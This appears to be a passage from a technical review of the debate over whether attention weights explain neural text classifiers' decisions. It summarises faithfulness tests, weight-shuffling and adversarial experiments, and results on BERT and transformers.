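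People have used maps of attention weights for more than illustration. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, mention researchers who used the weights to check whether a program that predicts people's occupations was relying on words such as "he" and "she". The practice has continued despite the criticism. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers the sentences with the highest weights as an explanation of a legal prediction.

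Critics of using attention weights to explain a model's decisions accept that the weights are part of the computation, but they deny that anyone can tell from the weights alone which words the output depended on.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The highlighted "waste" is plausible because a human reader would probably point to the same word, so it is easy to accept the map without checking whether the model depended on that word.

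Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, because the judge will believe it shows how the program made the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement can't test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlighting, because they would trust the answers where it looked sensible, yet the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.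 A test of faithfulness therefore has to change something in the text or the model and measure what happens to the output.

### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, large weights should fall on words that also matter by other measures, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on models with a single attention layer.

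1. An encoder made of two LSTMs, one reading left to right and the other right to left, computes a vector hₜ for each word.
2. The attention layer combines these vectors into one, h = Σₜ αₜhₜ, with softmax weights αₜ.
3. A final layer computes the prediction from h. With two classes, this is ŷ = σ(θ · h), where θ is a learned vector and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

The models classified reviews, news articles, forum posts and hospital discharge summaries, answered questions about a text, and judged how one sentence relates to another. For each text, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

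They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

The table gives average correlations for the LSTM encoder and for a much simpler one. The simpler encoder transforms each word's vector separately and passes no information between words, so attention takes a weighted average of the words. A range means the correlation differed between classes.

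| Task | LSTM, gradient | Simple encoder, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
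| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. A correlation of 0.65 means they agree on about 82 percent. On the baseball and hockey posts, the LSTM's correlation of about 0.1 means 55 percent agreement, so a reader could learn almost nothing from its weights about which words mattered as measured by the gradient.

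Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is ground truth. Most words in a review hardly matter, and their nearly random order lowers τ even if the rankings agree on the few words that do matter. But this noise should lower τ just as much between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings. Those two generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the weights, by more than 0.2 on average, though SNLI was an exception. Weights and importance may still agree well on just the top few words, which τ over a whole text can't show.

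### How a recurrent encoder blurs the weights

The difference between the two encoders suggests where the trouble lies. With the simple encoder, hₜ depends only on word t. If the weights are held fixed, the reaction of the prediction to a small change in the word's input xₜ is proportional to

αₜ θ · (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

where ∂hₜ/∂xₜ describes how the word's vector changes with its input. The attention weight is itself a factor in the gradient, so part of the high correlation is built in. That doesn't make it an artefact, because in such a model the weight really does scale the influence of one word.

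An LSTM passes information from word to word before attention is applied, so every vector can depend on every word. The reaction then becomes

Σₛ αₛ θ · (∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

where s runs over all positions. A word can influence the prediction through vectors at many other positions, and its own weight is only one term in the sum. In "what a waste of time", the left-to-right LSTM reads "waste" before "time", and the right-to-left LSTM reads it before "what". The vectors at "time" and "what" may both represent the complaint, and a heat map would colour those words although the information came from "waste".

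In the extreme case, every word's vector carries the same negative signal, and the weights make no difference. If θ · hₜ is −4.6 at each position, the weighted sum is −4.6 for any weights that add up to 1, and the prediction is always 0.01. Real vectors differ more than this, but an LSTM can carry general information across a long stretch of text, such as the topic in Khandelwal and colleagues' tests. The tone of a review is the same kind of information.

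### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace next kept the encoder's vectors fixed, shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For the "waste of time" review, the median change was 0.006. In many other texts, one word also held a large share of the weight, yet shuffling the weights hardly changed the output.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and has a maximum of about 0.69, reached when two sets put all their weight on different words. The difference often came close to the maximum. In the film review, they found weights that highlight "was" instead of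 "waste" and still give a prediction of 0.01. Such alternatives were only somewhat harder to find when one word had a very large weight.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternatives fairly close to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in a discharge summary indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. In summaries without such words, the weights again made little difference.

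The search is the best-known part of the paper, but it is weaker evidence than the shuffling. Pruthi and colleagues object that there are endless possible sets of weights, so it's no surprise that several give the same prediction. They also object that the model never produces the alternative weights, so nobody would be shown them. Counting the free weights supports the first objection. The average IMDB review has 179 words, and its weights must add up to 1, so 178 of them can vary freely. A prediction between two classes depends only on the number θ · h, and keeping that number constant removes just one more degree of freedom. Shuffling is less open to this objection because it doesn't select weights that preserve the prediction.

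A text may also contain several good reasons for the same verdict. If a review calls a film both boring and badly acted, weights on either phrase could support a negative prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued similarly in their reply that weights can offer an explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace had already considered this possibility in their original paper, and they hold that a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons, though they grant that others may accept a sufficient one. A sufficient reason is not enough for someone checking whether a program relied on gender, because the words left unhighlighted may also have influenced the decision.

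### Removing the item with the largest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently at about the same time, used an easier test. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance. If the weights failed even this test, the mixing of words in the encoder couldn't fully explain the failure.

Serrano and Smith's main models process a document in two stages. One attention layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and a second combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. Serrano and Smith tested the second layer's weights. They set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, so that weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, would become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that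 never happened in training. They then checked whether the model still predicted the same class.

The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted one of five or ten ratings for reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The table, calculated from the results in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, gives the percentage of decisions by the models with recurrent encoders that stayed the same when one sentence, chosen in four ways, was removed. The gradient here measures how much the model's confidence in its decision changes with a small increase in a sentence's weight.

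| Data set | Sentences per text | Random sentence | Largest weight | Largest gradient | Largest weight × gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 89.2 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 96.4 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 94.7 | 89.8 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 87.0 | 86.1 |

Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight left between 86 and 91 percent of decisions unchanged, even though a heat map would have presented that sentence as the main reason for the decision. Serrano and Smith found this result startling, given how few sentences most of the texts have.

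The other columns make the result look less damaging. Removing any single sentence, even the one with the largest gradient, left most decisions unchanged. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic, so no single sentence is necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a heat map rests on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently. When two sentences each suffice, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant.

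The weights also did clearly better than chance. In 74 to 90 percent of the texts where removing only one of the two sentences changed the decision, that sentence was the one with the largest weight, not the random one. Removing the top sentence also almost always moved the output probabilities further, and the exceptions mostly occurred when the two weights were close. But a much larger weight didn't guarantee a much larger effect. Even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher, removing it often had nearly the same effect on the output as removing the random one.

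### Which ranking finds the deciding items

When several sentences support a decision, a useful ranking should put them at the top. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. The fewer removals this took, the better the ranking had identified what the decision depended on. They compared ranking by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and at random.

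The weights can mislead in this test. Suppose a review has three sentences, and the model classifies it as positive if the weighted sum of their signals is above zero.

| Sentence | Weight | Signal | Weight × signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plot summary | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| Complaint | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | +0.5 |

Removing the plot summary, which has the largest weight, doesn't change the verdict. The other weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the sum rises to +1.0. Removing the praise instead changes the remaining weights to about 0.71 and 0.29, and the sum falls to about −0.57, which changes the verdict. Removing sentences in order of weight therefore takes two removals to change the verdict, while removing them in order of gradient takes only one, because the gradient reflects each sentence's signal. The weights alone don't show which way a sentence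 pushes the verdict, just as the weight on "river" or "savings" in the earlier example didn't show which sense of "bank" it favoured.

Serrano and Smith tested 24 models, 16 of which had an encoder that mixed information between neighbouring words or across the text. Some of the models had a single attention layer over all the words of a document. For 10 of the 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient found a smaller set that changed the decision than ranking by attention did in more than half of the texts. For all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by attention still often found a smaller set than random order did.

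The gradient's advantage appears mostly when a decision depends on several items. For the single most important item, the comparison slightly favours attention. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest weight changed more decisions than removing the one with the largest gradient. The product of weight and gradient did better than the weight alone in all 24. The weights therefore contain useful information about importance, but Serrano and Smith's results show that multiplying them by the gradient gives a better guide.

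Even with the better rankings, it often took many removals to change the decision. In models with attention over the words, a document has up to several hundred weights, most of them tiny. With recurrent encoders, the decision frequently changed only after a large share of the words had been removed, including many with small weights. A heat map with a few bright words would be misleading in such a case. A complete list of the words that mattered might be faithful but could be too long to help anyone.

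These comparisons also provide a standard for judging later claims. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* supports its explanations by checking how the predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are left out. A change is evidence that those sentences matter, but showing that the weights are a good way to find important sentences would also require a comparison with sentences chosen in other ways.

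### What the encoder changes

Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder, and the results support the explanation that Jain and Wallace proposed. With attention over words, decisions changed much sooner when a convolutional encoder let each word's vector draw only on its two nearest neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention generally did at least as well as ranking by gradient, though ranking by the product of the two often did better than either.

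Single removals mostly show the same pattern. In the models that weight sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence left 85.6 percent of IMDB decisions unchanged with a recurrent encoder and 58.6 percent without an encoder. On Amazon reviews, the shares were 89.8 and 60.3 percent. Part of this difference arose because decisions made without an encoder were more fragile in general, not because the weights were better. Removing a random sentence changed 20 percent of the Amazon decisions in the model without an encoder and 5 percent in the recurrent one. Fragility doesn't explain why attention caught up with the gradient, though, since both rankings were tested on the same decisions.

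On Serrano and Smith's data, models without an encoder were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding recurrent models. Jain and Wallace's simple encoder was about as good as the LSTM at classification but markedly worse at answering questions, which more often requires combining several words or sentences. A recurrent encoder helps with such tasks by mixing information across words, but this mixing also makes it harder to trace a weight back to a word.

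### Which models the results cover

The evidence is strongest for classifiers with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over its output. In these models, the weights are a poor guide to which words mattered, and a heat map over the original text can highlight a word because of information that came from elsewhere. Serrano and Smith also found that the weights are an unreliable ranking of importance even for the vectors that the attention layer receives, although a vector with a large weight is more likely to have a large effect.

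Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can also train models to produce misleading attention weights. Even if studies of ordinarily trained models find that attention weights explain decisions, an auditor who has only a heat map from an interested party can't rely on those findings.

Neither of the two main studies tested a language model that writes text. Serrano and Smith looked only at the last attention layer of each model and warned that models with several heads, or with self-attention, might behave differently. Their test also depends on the model choosing among a small number of classes. When a model chooses its next word from tens of thousands, a trivial change can replace one good word with another, so a changed choice is weak evidence of what mattered. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes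 the question as contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly examined encoder models used for classification.

The results also support different conclusions for different models and texts. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies what the model did, so critics can always find a case where it fails. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. By that standard, a heat map from Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier deserves more trust when the model detects the disease than when it doesn't, and a map from their baseball and hockey classifier deserves very little.

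## The case that attention weights can be part of an explanation

The main defence of attention weights is *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the search for alternative weights, such as the set that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. They call the experiments showing that attention weights correlate only weakly with other measures of importance convincing, and they don't claim that the weights always explain a decision.

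### Two objections to swapping the weights

In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, the attention layer scores each word with a small learned function:

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ)

Here hₜ is the encoder's vector for word t, and the vector v and matrix W are learned along with the rest of the model. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The same v and W apply to every text, so moving a real model's weight from "waste" to "was" in one review would require a different v, W or encoder, which would change its weights in other reviews too. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately and inserted them by hand, so they didn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the inserted weights aren't as good an explanation as the originals, which the model learned to compute while also learning how to use them.

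Their other objection is that weights can provide an explanation without providing the only one. This is a good answer when the alternative weights highlight another good reason. But "was" is no reason to dislike a film, so in that case the defence depends on the first objection.

The first objection is weaker against the random shuffling, because if a prediction stays the same under almost any weights, the trained weights didn't determine it either.

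### Tasks that hardly need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests. The simplest is to train the same LSTM classifier with equal weights on all words, to see whether the task needs attention at all. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds; 1 is perfect. The last column comes from *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), in which Tutek and Šnajder trained similar models normally and made the weights uniform only afterwards.

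| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights in training | Loss | Loss if made uniform after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | the whole score |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
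| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

On the last three tasks, learned weights add almost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter drop the news articles and the sports posts from their other tests because, they write, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes some of the critics' strongest evidence, since the sports posts had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results.

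The last column makes that step harder to justify. A model trained with learned weights may come to depend on them, even if a model that never had them can find another way to do the task. On the sports posts, training with uniform weights lowers the score by 0.008, while imposing them on a finished model lowers it by 0.098, or by 0.352 if the model uses dot-product attention. An explanation is about the model at hand, so it doesn't matter much that a different model could have managed without attention. The column also supports the defence by showing that learned weights affect many predictions.

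### How much weights vary between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different models. To measure how much attention weights vary for this reason alone, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting numbers, and compared their attention weights with those of the original model on each text.

From one training run to the next, the weights hardly changed on the film-review sentences but often changed a lot on discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different alternative weights for those summaries, but that finding is less impressive if ordinary retraining produces similar differences.

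But this variation is also a reason to distrust the heat maps. If the highlighted words in a summary depend on the random start, the map a doctor reads reflects that training run as much as it reflects the patient.

### An adversary that has to work on every text

To meet their own objection to the per-text search, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to copy the original model's predictions with weights as different as possible. With two classes, its training loss for each text is

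loss = |ŷ′ − ŷ| − λ · KL(α′ ‖ α)

where ŷ′ and ŷ are the probabilities that the adversary and the original give to the positive class, and α′ and α are their attention weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. A single set of parameters has to produce the adversary's weights for all texts.

For each task, the table shows the most accurate adversary whose weights differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of more than 0.4. Jain and Wallace also used this measure.

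| Task | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in prediction | Difference in weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So trained models can have quite different attention weights and still make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants the weights to give the one true explanation of a decision. They also found that the per-text search had greatly exaggerated how much the weights could change while the predictions stayed nearly the same. In a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one word, while the adversary still gave more than 0.1 to each of several words.

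With a larger λ, the results differed between tasks. On IMDB, an adversary reached a difference of 0.691, nearly the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.888. On diabetes, reaching a similar difference lowered F1 to about 0.64. Evidently, a classifier of film reviews can put its weight almost anywhere, while one that has to find a few telling words in a long summary has less freedom.

When λ was zero and the adversary only had to copy predictions, its weights differed from the original's by 0.04 to 0.10. This suggests that models learn similar weights unless something pushes them apart. Tutek and Šnajder are wary of this kind of experiment because a model that has to copy even the original's mistakes will probably learn the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar weights. They add that a large difference in weights doesn't distinguish a misleading explanation from a second good one.

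Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the adversary test relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Two teachers can give an essay the same mark for different reasons, and each can report those reasons honestly. If the same is true of models, the adversary's and the original's weights may each be faithful to their own model. Jain and Wallace's search relies on a different assumption, that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions about similar texts. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether either assumption is true.

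### Weights as a guide for a simpler classifier

The remaining test gives the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler classifier, which processes each word separately, without access to its neighbours. The classifier combines the words in each text using the weights it is given, which it can't change. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help the classifier. The table gives F1 scores for different sources of weights, with the full LSTM in the last row for comparison.

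| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Full LSTM model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |

The simple classifier scores higher with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself, and comes close to the full model. The adversary's weights mostly work poorly. On SST, the classifier scores lower with them than the 0.67 it would get by calling every sentence positive. Anemia is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to the few words that indicate the condition, which kept this adversary's weights closer to the original's.

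This is good evidence that trained weights aren't arbitrary, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful. The test measures whether the weights fall on words that are informative by themselves. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a kind of importance that doesn't depend on the model, whereas faithfulness does. A doctor who had never run the LSTM could mark the informative words in each discharge summary, and those marks would probably guide the simple classifier well too.

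The IMDB adversary's weights gave the simple classifier a score of only 0.700, but the adversary itself scored 0.905 with the same weights. Its encoder must have carried information from other words to the positions with large weights. An accurate LSTM can therefore put large weights on uninformative words. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, so when an ordinary LSTM's weights fall on informative words, it probably used those words. It may also have used others, which the test can't detect.

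### What the explanation is for

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention weights explain a decision depends on what people mean by an explanation. Some researchers ask only for a plausible account of the decision, like the reasons people give for their own actions afterwards. By that standard, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and only people can judge whether an account is plausible. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that under this stricter definition, it would be a problem if different weights gave the same prediction, so they built a fairer test for such weights.

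Even the evidence on plausibility is mixed. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which the weights of recurrent classifiers fairly closely matched the words people highlighted, especially where the people agreed with each other. In another experiment, models gave much of their weight to punctuation.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask who needs the explanation. Most papers in the dispute don't say, but seem to have a developer in mind who wants to know which words mattered most for a prediction. The developer needs a faithful answer, whether or not it looks sensible. For this purpose, Bastings and Filippova see no case for attention weights, because saliency methods were designed for exactly this question. One of them scores word i as

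saliency(i) = ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the word's input vector and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to it. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates what this particular word contributed. Unlike an attention weight, the calculation follows the whole path from the input to the output. It needs one extra pass through the network and about one line of code. Researchers often judge attention weights by comparing them with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why they don't simply use the gradients.

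Bibal and colleagues answer that models already learn attention weights to perform better, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. That is a reason to try to improve the weights, but it doesn't make them accurate explanations. A better reply is that saliency methods have faults too. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some give unreliable results, that deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, and that a list of scores for single words is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

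The defenders conceded only that attention weights correlate weakly with other measures of importance. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and others (2021) compared attention with five established explanation methods, found little agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement between methods isn't a fair test. If so, the weak correlations are less evidence against attention than both sides thought in 2019. They are still some evidence, because Jain and Wallace's two reference measures generally agreed with each other.

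Grimsley and colleagues (2020) go further than the other critics. According to Bibal and colleagues, they argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the weights' effect from the rest of the network. The first objection to Jain and Wallace's search also starts from the fact that the weights belong to a larger trained system, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about using them as explanations.

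For other users, the weights may only need to be helpful. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which highlighting from a model whose attention had been trained on human-marked words helped people finish a task faster than ordinary or random highlighting did. This is a fair use of attention, as long as nobody treats the highlighting as a record of how the model decided.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

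Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no simplified account of a model can be perfectly faithful. If so, the useful question is how often a method goes wrong, and for which models and texts. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures one kind of error by removing the part of the input with the largest weight and checking whether the model becomes less confident in its prediction. If the model becomes more confident, that part was evidence against the prediction, and a reader of the heat map would have mistaken it for a reason.

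| Ranking | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

One review in the experiment contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classifies it as negative. The attention weights alone can't show that these phrases have opposite effects on the classification, but multiplying the weights by the gradient shows the direction of each effect and removes most of the errors.

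Whether an error rate of about 30 percent is acceptable depends on the use. It is acceptable for a developer who wants a few candidate words to test by other means, but not for a judge who has only the heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to be able to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice, but they leave the formal criteria for future work.

### Where weights track importance better

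One proposed condition is that the task involves two texts, as in translation or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Bibal and colleagues report experiments by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which altering the learned weights hurt performance much more on such tasks than in classifying a single text, and the weights appeared to match measures of importance. There is good reason to expect this difference, because with two texts the query comes from one, so the relevant words in the other change from case to case. A classifier of single texts usually has one learned query for all inputs, or none, and attention mostly scales each word's contribution.

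Other results are less favourable. Jain and Wallace found that the weights matched the gradients no better overall on pairs of texts than on film reviews. Bastings and Filippova cite a translation study in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did. A model can depend heavily on its weights even if they rank the words poorly.

The encoder has a clearer effect. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) put a single attention layer on top of five encoders, including BERT and the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They tested rankings much as Serrano and Smith did, but removed the words from the text itself. The table gives the average share of words they had to remove to change the decision, so lower is better.

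| Encoder | Ranked by weight | Weight × gradient | Weight × gradient, with word scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 59% | 52% | 29% |
| LSTM | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| GRU | 57% | 43% | 16% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 27% | 16% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 17% | 15% |

The rankings again work best with encoders that mix little or no information between words. Some models may change their decisions more easily than others, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

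The last column shows results for a modified model, in which Chrysostomou and Aletras multiply each word's contribution by a number sᵢ that the model learns for that word regardless of context. The summary of the text becomes Σᵢ αᵢsᵢhᵢ. This scaling greatly improves the rankings that combine weight and gradient, but has a mixed effect on rankings by weight alone. With scaling, removing the top-weighted word changed fewer decisions, 7.3 percent instead of 8.4 percent with one type of attention, probably because αᵢ is now only one of two numbers that multiply a word's vector.

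On 40 of 50 combinations of data set, encoder and attention type, their best ranking also needed fewer removals than three standard methods that don't use attention. But they applied those methods to models without scaling, so the comparison changes the model as well as the explanation and doesn't show that attention explains a given model better.

Tutek and Šnajder changed the training objective instead. One version adds a penalty for the distance between each word's encoder vector hₜ and its input vector, so that hₜ continues to represent mainly that word. Another also trains the model to predict hidden words, as BERT does. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by 13 points in the ordinary model, 43 in the model with the penalty and 27 in the one that predicted hidden words. The new objectives lowered accuracy by only about one point.

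They also calculated what the model would predict if all the weight were on a single word. For correctly classified news articles, a single word's vector in the ordinary model gave the right class an average probability of 0.89. Moving the weight made little difference because the vector at nearly every position was enough to predict the class. With the penalty, the average dropped to 0.62, closer to chance.

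This makes it more reasonable to treat a weight as information about a word, because the prediction depends more on the weights and each vector is more closely related to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder still don't consider the explanations foolproof. They also define weights as faithful if they favour the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions.

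This case weakens as models gain layers. In Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests on IMDB, shuffling an ordinary model's attention weights lowered its score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The penalty still made a difference with three layers, where shuffling lowered the score by 21.3 points, but its effect was half as large as with one layer. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the largest weight pointed in the wrong direction more often as they added layers.

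## What an attention weight leaves out in a many-layered model

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, whose output went almost directly to the prediction. A large language model has dozens, so earlier layers have already changed the vectors that a head combines, and later layers will change the head's output.

### The size of what each token passes on

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight, so the token's contribution depends on both. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3. The token with the larger weight contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the other contributes one of length 0.6, more than seven times as long.

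Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ

where xⱼ is the running vector of token j, Wᵛ and bᵛ turn it into a value, and Wᴼ is this head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. They measure a token's contribution by the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) instead of by αᵢⱼ alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths of f(x) typically varied by about 22 percent around their mean, and in the most uneven head the longest was 13 times the shortest. The correction mattered most for the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Other researchers had found that many heads put a lot of weight on the separator, but that changing this weight barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and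 colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, so the two factors largely cancel and the separator contributes little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

Common words such as "the" also have short vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x) but only 0.06 with the attention weight. A heat map of the weights therefore shows little of how BERT reduces the influence of uninformative words.

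For translation, Kobayashi and colleagues compared both measures with word alignments made by people. They matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, using contributions instead of weights reduced the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent. GIZA++, a program built for aligning words, had an error rate of 21.0 percent.

Those figures are for matching German words with the English word the decoder had just read. When German words were matched with the word it was about to write, the error rates were 47.7 and 41.4 percent. When the decoder has read "a" and is about to write "student", heads in early layers tend to put their weight on "ein", the German word for "a", and only later layers on "Schüler". Someone who used an early-layer map to explain "student" would therefore be looking at the wrong German word.

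Length doesn't capture direction, though. The contributions (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3, but they cancel when added. Multiplying weights by gradients, as Serrano and Smith did, takes direction into account, but only for one particular output.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, for long enough texts, a transformer head always has other weights that leave its output exactly the same.

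1. Write the head's output at one position as Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, for n tokens whose values have d entries each.
2. Change each weight by an amount δⱼ. The output stays the same if Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0, which is one equation for each of the d entries.
3. The new weights still sum to 1 if Σⱼ δⱼ = 0, which adds one more equation.
4. There are now d + 1 linear equations in n unknowns. If n is at least d + 2, they always have a solution in which some weights change.
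5. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough multiple of these changes keeps every weight positive.

With the values 0, 1 and 2, d is 1 and n is 3, which is just enough. Changes in the proportions 1, −2 and 1 satisfy both conditions. They can turn the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) into (0.5, 0, 0.5), and both sets give an output of 1. (A softmax can't produce an exact zero, but it can produce weights like 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49.) With 64 entries per value, 66 tokens are enough. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the output.

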